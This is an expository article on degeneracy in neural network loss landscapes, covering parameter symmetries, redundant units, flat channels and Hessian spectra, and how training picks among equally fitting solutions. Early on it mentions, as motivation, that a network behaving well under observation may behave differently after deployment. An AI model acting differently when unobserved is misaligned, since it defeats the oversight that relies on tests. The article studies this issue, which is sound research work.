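# Degeneracy in neural network loss landscapes and how training selects among solutions that fit equally well

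## Parameters, functions and loss: what it means for two solutions to fit equally well

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples, and the loss is a single number that measures how bad the fit is. The loss across all possible parameter choices forms a landscape. In modern networks, the lowest part of this landscape is seldom a single point. More often it is a curve or a many-dimensional surface along which the parameters change but the loss does not. Researchers call this degeneracy. Some points on such a surface represent the same function with different parameters, while others represent different functions that agree on the examples but differ on other inputs. Because the loss is equal at all these points, something else must determine which one training reaches.

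The question belongs to statistics and optimisation theory. It also interests AI safety researchers because, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, a network that behaved well under observation may behave differently after deployment, depending on which solution training found.

### From parameters to loss

A neural network is built from layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An image classifier stacks layers until one score per category comes out, and its answer is the category with the highest score. The weights and biases together are the parameters. One complete setting of them, usually written θ, is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each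 parameter. For a small image classifier from 2016, that was 1,649,402 dimensions.

Much of the subject depends on distinguishing a setting θ, which is a list of numbers, from the function f_θ that the network computes with those numbers. The parameter–function map takes each setting to its function. The term goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which also notes that the map is many-to-one in models with redundancy. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the set of all settings that produce a function f the neutral space of f. The phrase comes from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce the same phenotype.

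Suppose the training data consist of n inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ. With squared error, the loss at θ is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

In classification, the natural measure is the fraction of examples the network gets wrong. This fraction changes in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow. Practitioners therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct label, and report the fraction of errors afterwards.

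The training loss is an average over a sample, but anyone using the network cares about the average over the whole distribution the sample came from. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives the standard terms for these two averages, empirical risk and expected risk. Plainer names are sample loss and expected loss. Researchers can't compute the expected loss because they don't know the distribution, so they estimate it by measuring the loss on data they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the expected loss and the sample loss.

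All this assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states explicitly. Held-out data estimate the expected loss only for the distribution they came from.

Training usually starts from a random θ and moves downhill. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and gradient descent repeats the update

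θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the small number η is the step size, or learning rate. On a large dataset an exact gradient is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small random batch of examples at each step. Weissmann rewrites an SGD step as an ordinary gradient step plus a noise term that averages to zero, whatever has happened in the run so far. SGD follows the true slope on average and jitters around it.

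At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the second derivatives of the loss describe its shape nearby. They form a matrix called the Hessian, H. A small displacement v from the minimum raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the eigenvalue is zero, the loss in that direction either stays constant or rises more slowly than a quadratic, as θ⁴ does near zero. Both cases count as degeneracy.

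### What "equally good" can mean

Two parameter settings θ and θ′ can fit equally well because they compute the same function, with f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every possible input x. No test on inputs and outputs could tell them apart, and their expected losses are equal for every data distribution.

Two parameter settings can also fit equally well in a weaker sense, by giving the same output on every training input even if their outputs differ on other inputs. Their sample losses are then equal, whether the loss is squared error or another function of the same outputs, but their expected losses may differ.

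In a still weaker sense, two parameter settings can fit equally well because they have the same loss, even though their outputs differ on the training data. For example, if two training examples both have target 0, a network that outputs 1 and 0 has the same mean squared error, ½, as one that outputs 0 and 1, although they err on different examples.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran into this last case when they wanted to count the ways of changing a network's parameters without changing what it computes. Unless the network has reached the best possible loss, a region of equal loss may contain different functions whose errors happen to average out the same. Their remedy is a "behavioral loss", which compares the altered network with the original network instead of with the targets:

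L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − f_θ*(xᵢ)‖²,

where θ* is the original setting. It is zero only when the outputs match on every training input. That is stricter than equal loss, though it still leaves all other inputs open.

With squared error, equal loss implies equal outputs on the training data when the loss is zero. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so any two parameter settings with zero loss both reproduce the targets exactly. Such settings are called interpolating solutions. The term is used more loosely in classification, where two networks can label every training image correctly and still produce quite different scores.

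The word "function" can also mean different things. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the parameter–function map so that a function may be a rule for all inputs or a table of outputs on a chosen dataset. Its experiments always use the table, which is a string of labels on one particular training set and test set. This is sensible because nobody can compare two networks on every possible image, but two networks that count as the same function may still label images outside those sets differently.

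### Two models small enough to solve by hand

Model A is f(x) = abx, a network with two layers, one weight in each, and no nonlinearity. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) derives its loss from ordinary regression. Scale the data so that the average of x² is 1 and the average of xy is 1. The mean squared error of a prediction wx is then w² − 2w plus a constant, which is (w − 1)² plus another constant. Put w = ab, drop the constant, and the loss is

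L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. In the plane of a and b, these points form a hyperbola with one branch where both numbers are positive and another where both are negative. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−4, −¼) all lie on it, and at each of them the network computes f(x) = x. The output depends on a and b only through their product, so multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number doesn't change the function.

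The gradient of this loss is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)). At a = 2, b = ¼, the loss is ¼ and the gradient is (−¼, −2). One step with η = 0.1 leads to (2.025, 0.45), where the loss is below 0.01. The gradient also vanishes at the origin, which is not a minimum. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026), which opens with this model, classifies the origin as a strict saddle: the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs.

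Model B has two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂, and its training data contain only the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, with target 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = (a + b − 1)²,

and the solution set is the line a + b = 1. The point (1, 0) is a network that uses the first input and ignores the second. The point (0, 1) does the reverse, (½, ½) takes the average, and (3, −2) does something odd. All four output 1 on the training input. Give them x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and they output 1, 0, ½ and 3. On that input the output is simply a, so it can be any number at all.

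In both models, the solution set is a one-dimensional curve of zero loss in a two-dimensional space, and the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue at every point, in the direction along the curve. (The other eigenvalue is 4 everywhere in model B but varies along the hyperbola in model A.) The models differ in why their solutions fit equally well. Model A is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameters can give the same function, so no amount of data will single out one pair (a, b). In model B, every pair gives a different function, and many pairs fit equally well only because there is too little data. Adding the example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with target 1 would leave a = 1, b = 0 as the only solution.

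However, more data from the same source would not distinguish these solutions. If the source only produces inputs with x₁ = x₂, all solutions on the line have the same loss on held-out examples too, and therefore the same expected loss. They give different outputs only on out-of-distribution inputs with x₁ ≠ x₂.

The example of model B extends easily to other models. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a similar one, the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, and observes that once the training error is zero, the training objective no longer distinguishes among solutions. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to networks in general by counting constraints. With K parameters and N training examples, the data impose at most N conditions, which leaves at least K − N directions in which the parameters can move locally without changing the loss. This count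 assumes that each example has a single output and that the conditions do not intersect in some exceptional way. The small classifier of 2016 had about 33 parameters per training image. A large network has both the kind of flat direction found in model A and the kind found in model B, and the two cannot be told apart by their zero eigenvalues.

### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could memorise them, but they contained no pattern that would help it classify new images. The researchers then trained standard networks with SGD, using the same settings as for the true labels.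 The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent for runs without explicit regularisers (devices that discourage elaborate fits, such as a penalty on large weights). "Inception" is the 1,649,402-parameter classifier, and guessing would score 10.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
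| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network that had not been tuned for the task matched 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

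Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses d weights to define a direction in input space along which the n inputs fall at n different positions. The network has n hidden units, each with a threshold (n more weights), so that the first unit switches on just before the first input along this direction, the second between the first and second inputs, and so on. The first input activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to match the first target. The second input activates the first two units, and the second output weight corrects the output to match the second target. Repeating this step for the remaining inputs sets the last n weights, and the network then fits all n targets.

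A score of 10 per cent after training on random labels is not a failure, since nothing could have scored higher except by luck. But the results undermine one explanation of why networks generalise, which is that SGD only ever reaches a limited part of what the network can express. Classical statistical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when the class of available functions is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. A million-parameter network is not limited in that way, but the guarantee could still apply if the functions SGD reaches were. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why they are not. If the reachable class were limited, the gap would be small, and because random labels force the expected error up, the training error would have to rise with it, but it stayed near zero. They are also clear that this does not refute any theorem, because the classical guarantee covers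 all possible distributions at once, and a rich class may still do well on particular ones.

The experiment compares two training sets, whereas the selection problem concerns one. Zhang and colleagues mention a trick for linear models that connects the two, which is to fit the 50,000 training images with their true labels together with the 10,000 test images with random labels. The resulting model has a perfect training score but fails the test. By the theorem, a two-layer network with 122,352 weights has a parameter setting that does this for images of the size they used, and a network that memorised 50,000 random labels without trouble very probably has such settings too.

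Ordinary training on the true labels instead returns a setting that gets 85.75 per cent of the test images right, although these bad settings fit the training data equally well. Fitting the data therefore cannot explain the good test score. Mingard and colleagues infer that trained networks must have a bias towards functions that generalise on structured data. Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of this bias in SGD, and worked through the case of linear models. Mingard and colleagues instead place most of it in the parameter–function map, where it exists before the optimiser takes a step.

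## Different parameters that compute the same function

If Mingard and colleagues are right about the parameter–function map, it matters how many parameter settings compute each function and where they lie in parameter space. The settings that compute a given function form its neutral space, which mathematicians call its fibre.

Strictly, a parameter setting is identifiable if no other setting computes the same function. No ordinary network meets this standard, because reordering its hidden units gives a different setting with the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, therefore define identifiability relative to a group of known parameter symmetries. The parameters are identifiable up to that group if, for any two settings with the same function, some symmetry in the group turns one into the other.

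### Symmetries built into the architecture

Take a network with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias cᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. The nonlinear function is σ, and the output bias is d.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so exchanging (a₁, w₁, c₁) with (a₂, w₂, c₂) changes the parameters but not the function. This works for any σ and, in a deep network, separately in every hidden layer.

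Some older networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so

(−a) tanh(−w·x − c) = a tanh(w·x + c),

and reversing the sign of all the weights and the bias of one unit changes nothing.

The ReLU lacks this property but has another. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), and so

(a/λ) ReLU(λw·x + λc) = a ReLU(w·x + c).

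One can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ. Moving along one branch of the hyperbola in model A is the same operation without the nonlinearity.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention heads, which compare the positions in a text with one another and move information between them. If each row of the matrix X describes one position, a head computes

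softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_k) X W_V W_O,

where the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K each have d_k columns. They enter the formula only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Choose any invertible d_k × d_k matrix g, and replace W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ. The product becomes

(W_Q g⁻¹)(W_K gᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

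as before. Queries and keys live in a space whose coordinate axes have no meaning of their own, and g changes the axes. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O allow the same manoeuvre with an invertible d_v × d_v matrix, where d_v is the number of columns of W_V. Zhao and colleagues add that one can also reorder the heads in a layer.

### Separate copies and flat directions

Permutations and sign flips are discrete, so they produce separate copies of a solution scattered across parameter space. A layer of h tanh units has h! orders and 2^h choices of sign, which gives h!·2^h copies. That is 6 × 8 = 48 for h = 3 and about 3.7 billion for h = 10. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that all these copies lie on one sphere, since reordering parameters or changing their signs doesn't alter the sum of their squares.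 They also found wedge-shaped and cone-shaped regions that contain a copy of every solution but occupy only a tiny fraction of parameter space.

The count of 48 is exact only if all the copies are different. If two of the three units had identical weights, swapping them would leave the parameters unchanged. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) proves that the copies are all different when the network has no redundant units.

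It makes no practical difference which of the 48 copies training reaches, because the loss has the same shape around each. The copies contribute no zero eigenvalues to the Hessian.

Rescaling is different because λ can vary continuously. As λ moves away from 1, the parameters of a ReLU unit initially move in the direction (w, c, −a), and the function stays the same. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue in that direction, and each hidden unit contributes one such direction. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) extends the count to convolutional and residual networks. In convolutional networks, a whole channel (one filter applied across the image) counts as one unit. In residual networks, shortcuts add a block's input to its output. This ties the scale of the output to the scale of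 the input, so only the channels inside the block contribute independent directions.

An attention head contributes far more flat dimensions. The matrix g has d_k² free entries and its counterpart for values and outputs has d_v², so a head whose matrices have full rank has d_k² + d_v² flat dimensions. The original 2017 base transformer used d_k = d_v = 64 with vectors of length 512. Each head had 4 × 512 × 64 = 131,072 weights and 64² + 64² = 8,192 flat dimensions, or one for every sixteen weights, regardless of the training data. Many recent language models rotate the queries and keys by position-dependent angles before comparing them. In these models, only changes of axes that commute with the rotations preserve the function, which typically leaves d_k flat dimensions for queries and keys instead of d_k².

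### Redundant units and singular points

The symmetries described so far hold at every point in parameter space. At special points, other parameter changes also leave the function unchanged, because the network has a redundant unit.

If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values without changing the function. If two units have the same incoming weights and the same bias, the function depends only on the sum a₁ + a₂ of their outgoing weights, so any increase in one can be offset by an equal decrease in the other. If a ReLU unit's input is never positive, its outgoing weight has no effect, and neither do small changes to its incoming weights that keep the unit inactive.

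Whether a unit never fires depends on the inputs considered. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, a first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights will switch on for some of them. A unit that stays off for every training image may therefore switch on for an unusual one. Its free weights are then more like those in model B than those in model A, because they affect the function even though the training data do not constrain them.

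Redundant units also change the geometry of the solution set. Consider the single unit f(x) = a tanh(bx) with all targets equal to zero, and scale the data so that the average of x² is 1. For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, and the mean squared error is close to

L(a, b) = a²b².

The loss is zero if a = 0 or b = 0, so the solution set is a cross made of the two axes. At the point a = 1, b = 0, on one arm of the cross, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the arm and 2 across it. The loss forms an ordinary valley there, as it does along the hyperbola in model A. At the centre of the cross both eigenvalues are zero, but the loss still rises along the diagonal a = b = t, where it equals t⁴. Moving from the centre to a = b = 0.1 raises the loss to 0.0001, whereas changing b by 0.1 from the point on the arm raises it to about 0.01.

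The centre of the cross is a singular point. The floor there consists of two crossing lines, which no smooth curve describes, although the two zero eigenvalues suggest a two-dimensional floor. In an ordinary valley, one can discard the flat directions and use the quadratic approximation for the others. At the centre of the cross, the quadratic part is zero in every direction, so measuring such points requires the learning coefficient.

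Statisticians detect redundancy with the Fisher information matrix. For squared error with Gaussian noise, this matrix is proportional to the average over inputs of ∇f ∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. A direction in which no output changes, to first order, has eigenvalue zero. Bioli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the matrix has only positive eigenvalues if and only if no unit is redundant. In ReLU networks, rescaling gives the matrix a zero eigenvalue at every parameter setting, so these networks are singular models even at points in a smooth valley.

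Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, described the full fibre of a tanh network with redundant units, meaning all the parameter settings that compute the same function. The fibre is a union of simple, intersecting surfaces, and it is connected because one can rearrange the units using a blank unit, whose weights are all zero. One first copies the incoming weights and bias of unit 1 to the blank unit, which has no effect because the blank unit's outgoing weight is zero. One then shifts unit 1's outgoing weight to the blank unit, keeping the sum of the two outgoing weights constant. Unit 1 now contributes nothing, so one can set its remaining weights to zero and use it as the next blank. Each step follows a straight line in parameter space and leaves the function unchanged. Repeating these steps can put the units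 in any order, and a variant reverses their signs. If at least half of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two settings in the fibre.

A function that needs three tanh units corresponds to 48 isolated points in the parameter space of a three-unit network, but its fibre in a four-unit network is connected. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for deep networks in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. If the smallest network that fits the data perfectly does so at isolated points that are permutations of each other, adding one unit to each layer joins them all into one manifold.

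In tanh networks, parameter settings with redundant units have zero volume, so a random initialisation will not land on one. Farrugia-Roberts argues that they may still matter, because training does not choose parameters at random and a function that needs few units is an attractive solution. A trained network may also come close to a singular point without reaching it, and the loss near the centre of the cross is almost as flat as at the centre.

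### When the known symmetries are the only ones

In 1992, Sussmann proved that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips of the hidden units turn one into the other. A network is irreducible if no unit has a zero outgoing weight, no unit has incoming weights that are all zero, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign.

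Bioli and colleagues give a short proof. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh units and a constant, and this sum is zero for every input. But tanh units with different incoming weights and biases are linearly independent of each other and of the constant, as long as a unit and its sign-flipped version count as the same. The sum can therefore be zero only if each unit in one network cancels with the same unit in the other, possibly with its signs reversed.

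Sussmann's theorem applies even if the two functions are known to agree only on a small open region of inputs, because tanh networks are analytic and their values on that region determine them everywhere. Agreement on a finite training set is not enough, because the data give the function's values at only finitely many points.

Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers and showed that the function also determines the number of layers and units. Their proof needs conditions that hold for almost all parameter settings, including that the biases in a layer are nonzero and differ in absolute value, and that the ratios between certain weights are not simple fractions. According to Farrugia-Roberts, Chen and colleagues proved that permutations and sign flips generate every analytic transformation of the whole parameter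 space that preserves the function of a multilayer tanh network.

ReLU networks are harder. They consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and different arrangements of units can produce the same kinks. For example,

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

for every x, although neither rescaling nor permutation turns the left side into the right. The identity comes from ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Reversing a unit leaves behind a linear term, and here the terms from the two units cancel up to a constant.

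This example depends on an exact cancellation, but other redundancies fill whole regions of parameter space. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, measure them with the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways the function can change when the parameters move slightly. Formally, it is the largest rank, over all finite sets of inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Subtracting the functional dimension from the number of parameters gives the number of independent directions that leave the function unchanged to first order.

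One of their examples has seven parameters:

f(x) = ReLU(p·ReLU(ax + b) + q·ReLU(cx + d) + r).

When d is negative and the other six parameters are positive, the graph is flat at height r up to x = −b/a, rises with slope pa up to x = −d/c, and continues with slope pa + qc. Two kink positions, two slopes and a height determine the function, so the functional dimension is 5. The two remaining dimensions are the rescalings of the two hidden units. When c and q are positive and the other five are negative, the inner unit with weight a only lowers the sum where it is already negative, and the outer ReLU outputs zero there. The graph is zero up to a single kink and then rises with slope qc. The kink position and the slope determine the function, so the parameters can move in five dimensions without changing it. Inequalities define both cases, so both occupy positive volume in parameter space. A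 randomly initialised ReLU network can therefore start in a region with redundancy beyond rescaling, which has no parallel in irreducible tanh networks.

The functional dimension can vary even within one fibre. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2)) both compute ReLU(x + 1). Grigsby and colleagues show that the functional dimension is at least 4 at the first parameter setting and 2 at the second. Small parameter changes can therefore produce a wider range of functions from the first setting than from the second.

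Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved positive results for networks whose layers never get wider from one to the next, and Grigsby and colleagues (2023) did so for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers every architecture in which the input and all hidden layers have width two or more. Each of these architectures has a region of parameter space with positive volume in which the function determines the parameters up to rescaling and permutation, so the largest functional dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The width condition is necessary in general. Grigsby and colleagues show that a chain of any length with one ReLU unit per layer has functional dimension at most 4.

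"Most" in the title refers to architectures, and a region of positive volume may still be a small part of parameter space. Grillo and Montúfar construct another region of positive volume where no smaller version of the network computes the same function, but the parameters can still move continuously, by more than rescaling, without changing the function. Removing every unnecessary unit therefore does not guarantee identifiability. Zhao and colleagues report experiments from 2023 in which wider networks were more likely to be free of these hidden redundancies and deeper networks were less likely.

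Deng and colleagues prove that rescaling and permutation are the only symmetries of ReLU networks if a symmetry must be a very smooth transformation that preserves the function at every point in parameter space. The hidden redundancies exist only in parts of the space, and none extends to such a transformation of the whole.

These results allow an estimate of how much of a network's flatness comes from parameters that compute the same function. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three hidden layers of 512 units, which has 1,735,178 parameters and 1,536 hidden units. Fixing all ten outputs on all 50,000 training images imposes at most 500,000 conditions, so the parameters can move in at least 1.2 million dimensions without changing those outputs. Where the functional dimension is at its maximum, only 1,536 of these dimensions preserve the function on every input. Movement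 in the others changes the output on some input outside the training set.

### Channels to infinity

Duplicate units also create lines of points where the gradient is zero. Suppose training has brought a small network to one such point, and one of its units, with outgoing weight a, is then split into two units with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that the gradient of the larger network is zero for every value of γ. Most points on this line are saddles, from which training can escape.

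Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that in small networks without biases, 10 to 30 per cent of runs ended on a stretch of such a line that was a local minimum. Adding biases removed almost all of these stretches. But they also found long channels beside the lines. Along these channels, the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while the outgoing weights of two units grow towards plus and minus infinity and their incoming weights approach each other.

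To see what the two units compute, write their incoming weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length one, ε is small, and x includes a constant entry for the bias. Let their outgoing weights be c/2 + s/(2ε) and c/2 − s/(2ε). The large parts of the outgoing weights multiply the difference between two nearly equal functions. Dividing such a difference by the spacing 2ε gives approximately a derivative, so as ε shrinks to zero the sum of the two units tends to

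c σ(w·x) + s (Δ·x) σ′(w·x).

The second term is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate, σ′(w·x). Engineers build components of this form, called gated linear units, into some networks. Here, two units in an ordinary layer approximate one when pushed to extremes.

Near the end of a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε², while the outgoing weights grow as 1/ε. The slope along the channel is therefore proportional to ε³, so when the weights become ten times larger, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller. The curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, so in practice it stalls at finite weights. Without closer inspection, the stopping point looks like an ordinary flat minimum.

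Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with up to three hidden layers on regression tasks, from standard random initialisations, and found channels with every dataset. Rougher target functions produced more channels. The final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. In an example with four parameters, they showed that the best solution lies at infinity, at the end of a channel. They have no general proof that channels continue forever, and nobody has measured how common channels are in large models.

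Unlike the exact redundancies, a channel changes the function slightly along its whole length. Two units far along a channel look like duplicates because their incoming weights are almost identical. But merging them by adding their outgoing weights, as one can with true duplicates, would cancel the large parts of those weights, leaving only c σ(w·x) and losing the gated term.

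## Different functions that fit the same training data

Rescaling accounts for very few of the flat dimensions in the CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers. Most of the others exist because 50,000 images impose too few conditions to determine the parameters, as one training input does in model B.

### Counting parameters and conditions

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, rigorously proved the result suggested by counting parameters and conditions. If a network has P parameters and N training examples, each with a single number as its target, and P is larger than N, then the parameter settings with zero squared error generically form a smooth surface of dimension P − N.

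The proof puts the N errors into one list,

E(θ) = (f_θ(x₁) − y₁, …, f_θ(x_N) − y_N),

so the solution set is the set of points where E(θ) = 0. That is N equations, and each one normally lowers the dimension by one. In three dimensions, for instance, one equation leaves a surface and two leave a curve. The rule can fail where two of the surfaces touch instead of crossing. By Sard's theorem, a standard result in geometry, such failures happen only for exceptional targets, and an arbitrarily small change to the targets avoids them. This is what "generically" means here.

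Cooper assumes that the inputs are all different and that the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters, which holds for tanh but not for ReLU. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any solutions exist. Cooper shows that they do for networks that use a smoothed ReLU and have at least N units in the last hidden layer, and suggests in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) that solutions exist at much smaller widths. If each example has ℓ outputs, the solution set has dimension P − ℓN.

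Model B has two parameters and one training example, so the count gives 2 − 1 = 1, the dimension of the line a + b = 1. Cooper also proves that where the surfaces cross cleanly, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues and P − N zeros. Model B's eigenvalues are 4 and 0. Model A, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, also has one positive eigenvalue and one zero, but all its solutions compute the same function. The count therefore gives the dimension of the solution set, but not how many different functions the solutions compute.

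### Examples that impose the same condition

The solution set can have more than P − N dimensions if some training examples add no new condition. A small parameter change v changes the network's output on input xᵢ by about gᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. To first order, v therefore preserves all training outputs if it is perpendicular to every gᵢ. If only r of the N gradients are linearly independent, there are P − r independent directions that meet this condition. At zero squared error, the Hessian is (2/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, which has exactly P − r zero eigenvalues.

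A 2022 essay, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, attributes much of this dependence to networks that discard information about their inputs. If several inputs produce identical activations in some layer, all later layers compute the same values for them, so their gradients have the same entries for later parameters and can differ only for earlier ones. With p earlier parameters, at most p + 1 of these gradients are linearly independent, however many inputs share those activations. A ReLU unit that is off adds to the effect because its incoming weights then have zero gradient.

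A network with four parameters shows this:

f(x) = c·ReLU(ax + b) + d,

trained on the inputs −2, −1 and 1 with targets 0, 0 and 1. The count gives 4 − 3 = 1. One solution is a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, which makes f(x) = ReLU(x). The unit is off for both −2 and −1, so the network cannot tell these inputs apart, and both have the gradient (0, 0, 0, 1). The gradient for the input 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1). Only two gradients are independent, which leaves two flat dimensions. One is the usual rescaling. In the other, the kink in the graph slides between −1 and 1 while the slope adjusts to keep f(1) = 1. With the kink at 0, f(2) is 2; with the kink at ½, f(2) is 3.

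The extra dimension exists only because two targets are exactly equal. If the target at −1 were 0.01, the kink would have to be at about −1.02 and only the rescaling would remain, as expected from the count. If that target were −0.01, there would be no solution. Cooper's theorem excludes such coincidences as exceptional, but equal targets are normal in classification, where every picture of a cat has the same label.

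Dependence has other causes. In model B, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have parallel gradients even though the network gives them different outputs. More generally, if the inputs to a layer lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, each unit's incoming weights can change in d − k directions without affecting the network's outputs on the data. Images come close to lying in such a subspace because their pixels are correlated. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that parameter changes can then produce functions that agree closely on the inputs a network receives and differ substantially elsewhere.

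Counting zero eigenvalues can also overstate the dimension of the solution set, as it does at the centre of the cross in a tanh(bx). Training also doesn't necessarily reach a larger solution set more often. In the essay's experiments with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, the dimension of the solution set poorly predicted which solution training found.

### The Hessian of trained networks

If most directions are flat, most eigenvalues of the Hessian at a trained network should be near zero. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun and colleagues found this pattern in small networks, with a bulk of eigenvalues around zero and a few large outliers. Enlarging the network concentrated the bulk more sharply at zero without changing the outliers, while changing the data moved the outliers.

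In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Papyan confirmed the pattern for an image classifier with 28 million parameters and found about as many outliers as classes. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, the data impose at most 500,000 conditions, so more than 98 per cent of directions would be flat on that count alone.

That figure is exact only at zero loss. Elsewhere the Hessian for squared error has a second term,

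H = (2/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (2/N) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f_θ(xᵢ),

and cross-entropy gives a similar sum. Papyan traced the outliers to the first term and most of the bulk to the second. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao argued in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) that the many tiny eigenvalues in the bulk together hold a considerable part of the curvature. Many of the directions near zero are therefore only nearly flat.

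The shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) points out that the bulk persists when training examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the Hessian of the expected loss. Arjevani starts with a three-layer ReLU network that separates two clusters of points, and removes the bias of its last layer to make the network more symmetric. Symmetry then forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and the others to come in equal pairs. Restoring the bias splits the largest pair into two outliers and leaves most of the zeros in place. With k clusters, an eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 outliers, which would explain why their number grows with the number of classes. Arjevani works this out in detail for three-layer networks and only sketches it for transformers.

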